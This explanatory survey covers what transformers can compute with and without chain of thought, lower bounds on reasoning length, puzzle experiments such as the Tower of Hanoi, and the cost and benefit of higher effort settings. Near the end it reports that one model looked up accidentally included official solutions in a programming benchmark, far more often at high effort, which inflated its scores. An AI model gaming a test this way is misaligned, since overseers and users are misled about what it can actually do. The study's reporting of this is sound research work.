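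A transformer whose chain of thought grows in proportion to the input can recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a finite-state machine can pick out. A single pass can't do this if TC0 and NC1 differ. The upper bound implies that a chain of linear length is too short for any problem that a Turing machine can solve in about n³ steps but not in n². Theorists proved in the 1960s that such problems exist.

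For directed graph connectivity, Merrill and Sabharwal's method needs about n² tokens of reasoning for an input of n tokens, because the transformer simulates a Turing machine that explores the graph one edge at a time. A street map that takes 10,000 tokens to describe would need roughly 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that shorter chains would be enough. Separate theorems deal with how short a chain can be for a particular problem.

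If the chain may grow as any polynomial in n, the lower and upper bounds match. A transformer can simulate n^c steps of a Turing machine in n^c tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate those tokens in at most about n^(2c) steps, which is still polynomial. Transformers with polynomially long chains therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They also point out that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible, since n^10, for example, is a polynomial.

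### Using the text as a tape

A transformer can imitate a Turing machine, even though the machine keeps overwriting its tape and a transformer can only add to the end of its text. The transformer records each change to the tape instead of the tape itself. Each token contains the machine's new state, the symbol it has just written, and the direction in which the head moved.

Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number written with its lowest digit first. The tape holds 1, 1, 0, which stands for 3, and the head starts on the first cell. The machine changes each 1 to a 0 and moves right until it finds a 0, changes that to a 1, and then heads back. The transformer's first three tokens would be

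- carry, 0, right
- carry, 0, right
- return, 1, left

and the tape would now hold 0, 0, 1, or 4. To produce the fourth token, the transformer needs to know which symbol is under the head, though the tape itself appears nowhere in the text. It finds out in three steps:

1. It adds up the moves. Right, right and left put the head one cell to the right of where it started, on the second cell.
2. It looks for the most recent step at which the head was on that cell, which was the second step.
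3. It takes the symbol written at that step, a 0. The original input had a 1 there, but the machine has since overwritten it.

If the head has never been on the cell, the transformer reads the symbol from the input. The current state, "return", is in the latest token, so the feed-forward network can use the symbol and the state to look up the next step.

The difficult part is recovering the position of the head, because attention computes averages rather than sums. A head on cell 2 is represented as 2/4 at step 4 but as 2/40 at step 40. Merrill and Sabharwal pair 2/4 with 1/4 and 2/40 with 1/40, then rescale each pair to a fixed length. Both pairs point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical, and pairs from different cells never match exactly. An extra term in the attention score then favours the latest matching step.

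### Removing the idealisations

This construction makes several assumptions that don't hold for real models. It uses "hard" attention, which gives all its weight to the best-matching tokens, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every token at least a little. Its numbers need more bits as the text grows, while real models use 16 or even 8 bits throughout. It also needs a slight change to the usual layer design and an unlimited context window (the text the model can take into account). Finally, its weights are set by hand to exactly the right values, not learned in training.

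Other researchers have since dropped some of these assumptions, usually with some drawback. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) dealt with softmax. A type of device is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some device of that type can carry out the same computation. Softmax is bad at finding one exact step in a long text but good at counting, so the paper's transformers imitate a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Counter machines can compute everything that Turing machines can. Each token names one action of the machine, and a counter's current value is its starting value plus the effect of all the actions so far.

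Such a machine finds parity by putting the number of 1s in a counter and repeatedly subtracting 2, rather than by keeping running parities as above. Starting from 6, the counter goes to 4, 2 and 0, so the number is even. Starting from 5, it goes to 3, 1 and −1, skipping 0, so the number is odd.

The chain has to be very long. To load an ordinary string into its counters, the transformer first writes filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the string. A 20-letter string takes more than two million filler tokens. The transformer also needs information about how far apart tokens are, without which it can't even recognise palindromes.

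Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks, such as checking whether a binary number is prime, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. The transformers given the distance information scored 100% on inputs of up to 300 symbols. Those without it scored at most 0.4% on inputs longer than those in training.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, kept hard attention and proved that a model doesn't have to grow to handle longer inputs. For any Turing machine, a transformer with a fixed number of weights, each with a fixed number of bits, can simulate it on inputs of any length. Longer inputs require only a longer context window and a matching change to the formula that marks how far back the window's oldest token is.

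Their transformer treats the window as a queue. Each new token pushes out the oldest one, and the tokens in the window hold the contents of the tape. The window therefore has to be about as long as the machine's memory, not its running time. Li and Wang proved that with a window of length s(n), where s(n) is at least n, these transformers solve exactly the problems in SPACE(s(n)).

A computation can need far more steps than cells of memory. Solving a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, may take an astronomical number of moves, but writing down the current position takes very little memory. The queue makes the imitation slow, however, because the whole tape has to pass through the window to get back to a given cell. A computation with t steps and s cells of memory can therefore take about t × s tokens, which is a billion tokens for a million steps on 1,000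 cells.

Brösamle and Eckstein's construction is the closest to models in actual use. They kept softmax and rounded the numbers inside the network, but let the number of layers and their width grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, so both roughly double when the chain grows from a thousand tokens to a million. Most of the numbers in the network are meant to be −1, 0 or 1, and an extra step in each layer corrects small errors from softmax and rounding by pushing each number back to the nearest of these values. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Rounding can break the earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits.

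They also analysed summarised chains of thought, which other researchers had already proposed in several forms. The model writes a segment of reasoning, summarises it, discards everything except the summary, and continues. If the summary records the machine's state, tape contents and head positions, nothing needed to continue the computation is lost. Summarising too often wastes tokens, while summarising too rarely fills up the context. If each segment's length is proportional to that of the summary, the total number of tokens is still proportional to the running time, but the context only has to be as long as the machine's memory.

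The table compares what each construction needs to simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps on s cells of memory, leaving out constant factors.

| Construction | Attention | Bits per number | Layers and width | Tokens written | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | log t | fixed | t | t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | t | fixed | exponential in t | exponential in t |
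| Li and Wang | hard | fixed | fixed | t × s | s |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log t | log t | t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | log log s | log s | t | s |

A chain of thought does not bring this power under all conditions. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the original transformer design, in which one stack of layers processes the prompt and another writes the output. They fixed the number of bits and gave the network no information about token positions. Such a transformer can respond only to how often each token occurs in the prompt, up to some maximum count. It can tell whether a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's. If its output never stops, it eventually repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice, so writing more gains nothing. Current language models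 have a single stack and receive information about positions, so this result doesn't carry over to them directly.

### The Sudoku experiment

Brösamle and Eckstein then tested whether their theorems predict anything about trained networks. They wrote a program that solves Sudokus by filling in digits until it hits a contradiction and then backtracking, and recorded its steps as text. Small transformers learned to imitate these records. Some learned each record as one long chain, and others learned it in segments of 512 tokens, each followed by a summary of the program's state. The puzzles came from a collection of about four million particularly hard Sudokus.

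With summaries, six layers were enough to learn the procedure well. A network of the same size without summaries did well on short chains, but when the training puzzles took up to 16,384 tokens, it failed on chains much shorter than that. As the text grows, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs more bits per number, while Brösamle and Eckstein's needs more layers and width. For the network without summaries, going from 16 to 32 bits made hardly any difference, but going from six layers to eight solved the problem.

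Larger networks with summaries could reason for far longer than they had in training. A 12-layer network trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take one million to nine million tokens each. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so the summaries don't get longer when the search does, and each segment is much like any other.

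This is impressive evidence that trained transformers can carry out very long computations, but the setting was favourable because the networks had a correct record of every step to copy from, for one algorithm and one type of puzzle. A reasoning model has to devise its own procedure and decide what belongs in a summary. Brösamle and Eckstein also warn that their theory is still too optimistic about finite-state machines, which are hard for transformers to learn even where suitable weights exist.

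### What Turing-completeness leaves out

In these theorems, Turing-completeness is a property of a family of networks. It means that for each computation, some member of the family has the right weights. A particular company's model is one member, with the weights that training produced, so the theorems don't show that it can perform every computation.

That model also has a finite context window, for example 256,000 tokens, so only finitely many texts fit into it. If the model always chooses the most probable token and the same text fills the window a second time, its output will repeat from then on. Strictly speaking, such a model is a finite-state machine with an immense number of states. So is a laptop, because its memory is also finite, so this matters only when a problem needs more memory than the window provides.

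The weights are the more serious gap. Li and Wang point out that one fixed transformer could run Levin's universal search, a procedure from the 1970s that tries all possible programs and solves any search problem as fast as the best program for it, up to a constant factor. In theory this is a kind of general reasoning ability, but the constant can be so large that the procedure never finishes in practice, and a transformer that ran it would be useless even though the theorem about it is true.

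Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper bounds also limit what trained models can do, but their lower bounds do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well.

### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers might be able to follow the five cups through any list in one pass. Nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P. If the two were equal, a wide enough transformer could solve in one pass every problem it can solve with a polynomially long chain.

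A chain of thought provably lets transformers solve some problems that they can't solve in a single pass. Logarithmic memory is enough to simulate a single pass, while Li and Wang's transformers, with a window proportional to the input length, can solve any problem that needs only linear memory. Theorists proved in the 1960s that some problems can be solved with linear memory but not with logarithmic memory. But the chains for such problems may be exponentially long.

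Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed TC0 versus P as open in August 2026. TC0 versus NC1 must have been open too, since NC1 is part of P and a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also have shown that it is smaller than P. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no strong lower bounds are known even for circuits with only three levels of threshold gates, which are closely related to majority gates. One obstacle is the "natural proofs" barrier, which means that the most common type of argument, if it worked against TC0, would also break forms of cryptography that most experts consider secure.

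Related questions have since been resolved quickly. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* as long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The result shows that no polynomial-size circuit that adds and multiplies numbers can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he expected a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Neither result would settle what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, because TC0 could still equal P even if P and NP differ.

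Two other assumptions of the field turned out to be false. The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. A month later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different, much simpler algorithm for 3SUM.

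Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the 26th of the same October. The hypothesis is an assumption from 1999 about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Voss adds that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

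None of the bounds on chains of thought uses these hypotheses, so the bounds all still hold. But people believed the hypotheses mainly because decades of effort had failed to produce a better algorithm, and much of the case for TC0 ≠ NC1 rests on similar failures. The refutations are a reason to be less confident that TC0 ≠ NC1, but only slightly, because the changes they brought were so small. For a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps, whereas TC0 = NC1 would mean that a fixed number of parallel rounds could replace a number of rounds that grows with the input.

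## How many steps a problem needs

A transformer can find the parity of a string by writing the running parity after each bit, which takes a million tokens for a million bits. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that this type of transformer cannot find the parity with a much shorter chain, such as a thousand tokens, whatever its weights.

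### Four problems without short chains

Attention in a transformer consists of several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens. These theorems apply to unique hard attention, where each head reads only the single token with the highest score. The number of layers and heads must be the same for all inputs, but the network can be any width and can differ for each input length. Because the theorems are impossibility results, allowing more networks makes them stronger.

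The table gives the results, leaving out constant factors.

| Problem | Every chain needs at least | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N tokens | running parities, N tokens |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N tokens, even for the middle digit alone | a method based on Fourier transforms, N log N tokens |
| Median of N numbers | N tokens | the lower half of the numbers in order, N tokens |
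| Whether a route exists in a network of V places and E one-way streets | E log V tokens | breadth-first search, E log V tokens |

Schoolbook multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is a million steps, while the Fourier method takes roughly 10,000. The last row confirms Merrill and Sabharwal's suspicion that their n² tokens for finding routes were more than necessary. A breadth-first search looks at all places one street away, then two streets away, and so on. The chain that records this search is about as long as the description of the map. But the chain needs a separate token for every place, so the vocabulary grows with the map.

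For any task that a finite-state machine can do, a hard-attention transformer needs either no chain of thought or one that grows in proportion to the length of the input. Following a ball under shuffled cups requires the growing chain. None of these results depends on an unproved conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

Amiri and colleagues don't prove any lower bound on chain length that grows much faster than the input length. A chain can simulate a Turing machine step for step, so a proof that some problem needs a chain of quadratic length would also prove that Turing machines need quadratic time to solve it. Such proofs are extremely hard to find, even for problems that theorists believe take exponential time.

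### Distracting the attention heads

Counting heads is not enough to prove the result for parity, even though every bit matters and a head reads only one token, because which token it reads can depend on the whole input. For example, every bit can also matter to the AND of a string, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1, but a single head is enough to compute it. The head gives the highest score to any 0, and the answer depends on whether the token it reads is a 0.

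The proof shows instead that someone who may choose part of the input can keep all the heads looking in the wrong places:

1. Fix a small fraction of the input bits in such a way that everything the network computes at any one input position depends on at most c of the remaining bits. The number c depends on the layers and heads but not on the length of the input.
2. Take the first token of the chain. For each head in each layer, find the position that could get the highest score under any choice of the remaining bits, and fix the c bits or fewer that give it that score. The head now looks there whatever the rest of the input contains. With L layers of H heads, this uses up at most c × H × L bits, and the first token is then the same for all remaining inputs.
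3. Do the same for every later token.

Suppose c × H × L is 100 and the first step fixed 100,000 bits of a million. A chain of 1,000 tokens fixes at most another 100,000, which leaves at least 800,000 bits free. The whole chain, including the answer, is then the same whatever values the free bits take. Flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the transformer must get some of these inputs wrong. The argument doesn't apply to the AND function, because a single fixed 0 settles its answer. To compute parity correctly, the transformer needs a chain long enough to fix all the free bits, so the chain's length must grow in proportion to the input.

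This is a worst-case result. A chain that is too short must fail on some inputs of every large enough length, but it need not fail on most of them.

### Thinned chains and rows of dots

Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers, with ordinary attention, on strings of up to 500 bits. The full chain of running parities worked at all lengths. Chains with only every second or third parity generally worked too, but sparser ones failed. This agrees with the theorem, because a chain with a third of the steps still grows in proportion to the input. For the median, leaving out every other number caused some failures.

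Other researchers had found that a model sometimes does better if it writes meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. The dots give it more forward passes. But they carry no results from one pass to the next, so the extra passes add parallel computation without adding sequential steps. Amiri and colleagues proved that no polynomial number of dots is enough for a transformer with hard attention to compute parity. An exponential number is enough, because the transformer can assign one dot to each possible input, compare the real input with all of them and look up the answer at the match. For 20 bits, this takes about a million dots, whereas writing out the running parities takes 20 tokens. In training, dots helped much less than real steps, even when there were far more dots than bits.

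The researchers then tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini on strings of 10 to 70 bits, on multiplying numbers with three to nine digits, and on finding the median of a list. On all three tasks, the chains that led to correct answers grew at least in proportion to the length of the input. R1 copied out the bits and counted the 1s, and it multiplied by the schoolbook method. Its multiplication was much less accurate from ten digits on. Neither model found a shortcut, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since a model may write far more than it needs to.

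### What changes with softmax attention

The softmax attention of real models can imitate most forms of hard attention, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, so chains that work with hard attention should largely work with softmax too. The lower bounds on chain length for hard attention do not carry over, because in some theoretical models a softmax transformer can count the 1s in a string and give the parity without a chain.

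Amiri and colleagues nevertheless found that their transformers failed without a chain, and they attribute this to the difficulty of learning a solution. Flipping any bit of a string flips its parity. Earlier work had shown that when weights compute such a sensitive function on long inputs, a small change ruins them, and training rarely finds such weights. The other three problems are sensitive in a similar way. It is an open question whether a softmax transformer could both express and learn a much shorter chain for any of the four.

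Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, prove a result on parity that does use softmax attention. It is an upper limit on the error that a trained transformer makes on new strings. As strings get longer, this limit grows linearly if the model writes a chain and exponentially if it doesn't. The theorem assumes an idealised learner that always finds small weights that tolerate small changes. The actual error could also be far below the limit, so the result doesn't prove that training without a chain must fail.

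### The Tower of Hanoi against a token limit

Some lower bounds hold for every type of attention because the answer itself is long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, n disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move only when all the others are on the spare peg, so a solution has to move the n − 1 smaller disks there, move the largest, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 moves for n disks.

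Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that a model uses about 10 tokens to write down a move. Under a limit of 64,000 tokens, the move list alone takes up the following:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5 times |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 164 times |

The largest puzzle whose full list of moves fits within the limit has 12 disks, and doubling the limit makes room for only one more. This holds for any model that writes out the whole list, however well it reasons. A model can find which disk moves at step k without the list, by counting how many times k can be divided evenly by 2. A million can be halved six times before it becomes odd, so the seventh-smallest disk moves at step one million of the 20-disk puzzle.

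Even a yes-or-no question can need an exponentially long chain. In 1981, theorists proved that deciding which player can force a win from a given chess position on an n-by-n board takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Transformers with polynomially long chains can solve only problems in P, so they cannot solve this one, and any fixed token budget is too small for some boards.

### Stopping and finishing

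A run with a token cap always stops, but the model may not have finished by then. A run that ends on its own may also be unfinished, because the model can generate the end marker, like any other token, too early. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The model made its first illegal move at move 23 and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had reached the target peg, though the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

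Without a cap on the number of steps, no general method can predict whether a run will ever end. A chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, so such a method could determine whether any given computer program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If a program could make the prediction, someone could write another that computes the prediction about itself and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

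Turing's theorem applies to idealised transformers with unlimited context. With a finite window, a model that always picks the most probable token eventually stops or starts repeating itself. But a window of 256,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^1,280,000 possible texts, so that could take longer than any practical deadline allows.

A program can catch some endless runs because the model repeats itself, but only a cap on length stops every run. In a case from *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a model was asked to solve an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi in which the number of times each disk moved had to follow the Fibonacci sequence. This is impossible because the sequence begins with 1 and 1, and two disks can't both reach the target peg in one move each. The model kept repeating the same sentence about what the problem might mean.

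### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, a group at Apple used puzzles of this kind to test how far reasoning models could get. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four whose difficulty they could raise gradually:

- the Tower of Hanoi
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there
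- Blocks World, in which stacks of blocks have to be rearranged

The prompt contained the rules, and a simulator checked every move. The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with the first two each compared with a version that did not reason first. Each model had 25 attempts per puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on larger ones. Accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), at four checkers of each colour in the checkers puzzle (24 moves), and mostly at three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). The number of moves therefore predicts difficulty poorly across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that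 the web contains few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

As puzzles became harder, the models wrote longer chains up to about the point of collapse, and then shorter ones, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included an algorithm for the solution, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, although Shojaee and colleagues had expected following a method to take much less work than finding one.

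That is a fair expectation for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt gave the standard recursive procedure. The algorithm for Checker Jumping was much less help, because it consisted of trying every possible move and backtracking from dead ends, which left the model with most of the work of finding a solution.

### Replies and counter-replies

Lawsen published a reply within days and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that models cut long lists short on purpose. In a replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the 64,000-token limit, but suggests that models misjudge how many tokens they have left.

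Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the models went wrong long before they reached their output limit. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023. They still removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also ruled out random token choice as the main cause, because R1 still collapsed when it always picked the most probable token. It failed at eight disks under that setting, but solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles when tokens were chosen randomly.

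Lawsen also correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The Apple group dropped those cases and noted that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on.

The third objection was that the test measured whether models would keep writing out moves, not whether they could find the method. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown that they understand integration. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a model that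 writes a correct program but a wrong move list can produce the method but can't reliably carry it out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time from the current position, so that length was no longer an obstacle. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, often moving back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

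Length was therefore only part of the problem. But the sudden collapse is weaker evidence than it seems, because a constant error rate per move would also produce a sharp drop. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve 53% of seven-disk puzzles, 28% with eight disks, 8% with nine and 0.6% with ten, since each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success.

The Apple results don't quite fit a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both, so the larger puzzle seems to have made even the early moves less reliable.

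### Later models on the same puzzles

Newer models still fail when they have to solve a large enough puzzle unaided. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy started high but dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers take the sharp drop as a sign that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, but the arithmetic above shows that small independent errors would also produce a sharp drop.

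Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. They split the task into separate calls to the model, each of which got only the current position and returned one move, so no chain grew long. The position contains everything needed to continue, as the summaries in summarised chains of thought do. The system repeated each call until one move was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out responses with warning signs such as a faulty format. Small models without special training in reasoning were enough.

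If a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, so the whole run succeeds about a third of the time. With k = 4, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

Voting works only if the model chooses the right move more often than any other. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They put the best strategy in the prompt and allowed no tools. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most checker moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, where adding votes only reinforces the error. The hard moves differed from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from the puzzle itself.

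When the votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model predict eight moves ahead, because a wrong move often leads to a visible contradiction later. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low effort solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The reasoning models in Apple's test failed at 24 moves, but they had to solve each puzzle in a single response.

These experiments all predate the models of November 2026, which may well get further. The systems that did best relied on people to divide the task into steps, and they didn't reduce the number of steps. Solving the puzzle with twenty disks still took more than a million moves, spread over more than a million calls.

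### Handing the steps to a program

Many current systems let a model write a program, run it and read the result. For the Tower of Hanoi, the chain then needs only a few lines of code, and the computer that runs them carries out the 2^n − 1 moves. The lower bounds on chains still hold, but they no longer limit what the whole system can do, because most of the steps take place outside the transformer. Success depends instead on how much time and memory the program needs and whether the model has written the right program. A processor almost never makes a mistake when it runs a loop, so one mistake in the code matters more than the error rate per move.

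How much a program shortens the chain depends on how much input the model has to copy into it. A Tower of Hanoi program needs only the number of disks. A parity program is just as short, but copying a million bits into it takes about as many tokens as writing out the running parities. The program shortens the chain only if it can read the bits directly, for instance from a file.

Because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell whether a program written by a model will finish, so developers limit the program's running time as well as the number of tokens. Even a fast program takes too long once the number of steps grows exponentially. In the legend behind the Tower of Hanoi, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes 585 billion years at one move per second. A program that makes a billion moves per second would need 585 years.

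## What thinking longer on a single attempt gains and loses

The lower bounds on chain length show that a chain of thought can be too short for a problem, but not what happens when a model that already has enough room keeps thinking. The extra tokens may let it finish a calculation, try another approach or notice a mistake. They may also lead it to abandon a correct answer.

### What sets the length of a chain

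A reasoning model ends its thinking by generating a special marker. Training determines how soon it tends to do so, and developers who offer effort levels train the model to adjust the length of its thinking to the chosen level.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use different methods to give models adjustable effort levels. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. DeepSeek built V4 from specialist models trained with different length penalties. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. A "high" effort setting therefore means something different for each model.

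Software can also control the length of a chain from outside the model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a method for this called budget forcing. To shorten a chain, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker once the chain reaches a limit, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen one, the software blocks the marker when the model would end its thinking and appends "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

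The model in these tests had 32 billion weights and learned to reason from only 1,000 example chains. Budget forcing raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. On 198 difficult science questions, its score rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, a gain of six questions. The AIME score stopped rising once the software had blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

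The choice of word matters less than whether the model can benefit from extra time. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a token trained to continue the model's thinking. The trained token worked better than "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but brought no significant gain elsewhere.

### Reading o1's curve

OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against thinking time on a logarithmic scale, and the points lie close to a rising straight line. The original graph had no numbers on its horizontal axis, but a later version did. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses those numbers to estimate that 100 times as much computation raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%.

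On such an axis, a straight line means that every tenfold increase adds the same amount, here 30 percentage points. Each doubling adds about nine points. If reaching 20% accuracy costs one cent per question, reaching 50% costs ten cents and reaching 80% costs a dollar. The line can't continue for long, because another tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 110%. Ord presumes it is the middle part of an S-shaped curve.

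Ord finds about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. For other pairings of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly. Training computation had to grow about 10,000-fold for the same gain. But a developer pays for training once, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every question.

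Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that brute force also produces a straight line on this kind of graph. When researchers ran ordinary language models on each problem up to thousands of times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, the share solved rose in much the same way. The shape of o1's curve is therefore little evidence that its thinking is more efficient than repeated guessing, though Forethought suspects that it is. The highest scores on such curves can be extremely expensive. The strongest o3 result on ARC-AGI in late 2024 cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person could do the task for $3.

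### Higher effort settings in 2026

Sun and colleagues measured what users of newer models get for the money. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, at each available effort level on four benchmarks. Two benchmarks consisted of math and science questions. In the other two, the model worked as an agent on multi-step programming or command-line tasks.

More effort usually solved more tasks overall, but not always. On the command-line benchmark, raising GPT-5.6-sol's effort from "high" to "xhigh" gained five tasks and lost eight, so the total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. A model can also lose some tasks when its total clearly improves. Inkling, an open model, solved 16 more science questions at "medium" than at "low", but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at "low".

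Such losses don't prove that extra effort made those tasks harder for the model. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at both effort levels will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one in 16% of cases by chance alone. Each agent task ran only once per level, and when Sun and colleagues repeated some runs on another benchmark, they found reversals about as often as chance would produce.

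The extra cost is much more certain than the benefit. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much on average as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on the programming tasks, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Part of the increase came from longer reasoning and part from additional steps, since an agent has to process the growing record of its work at each step. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost by adding steps. With it off, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.58 times as much as at "low".

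Higher effort also made GPT-5.6-sol more likely to look up answers. The project history in the programming benchmark accidentally included the official solutions, and the model looked them up in 15.9% of tasks at "low" and 75.0% at "xhigh". When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of effort on this benchmark may therefore come from looking up solutions.

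*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) also found that gains shrank sharply beyond a moderate reasoning level in every model family it examined that offers several levels. The highest level even lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a science test and of GPT-5.2 on a programming test.

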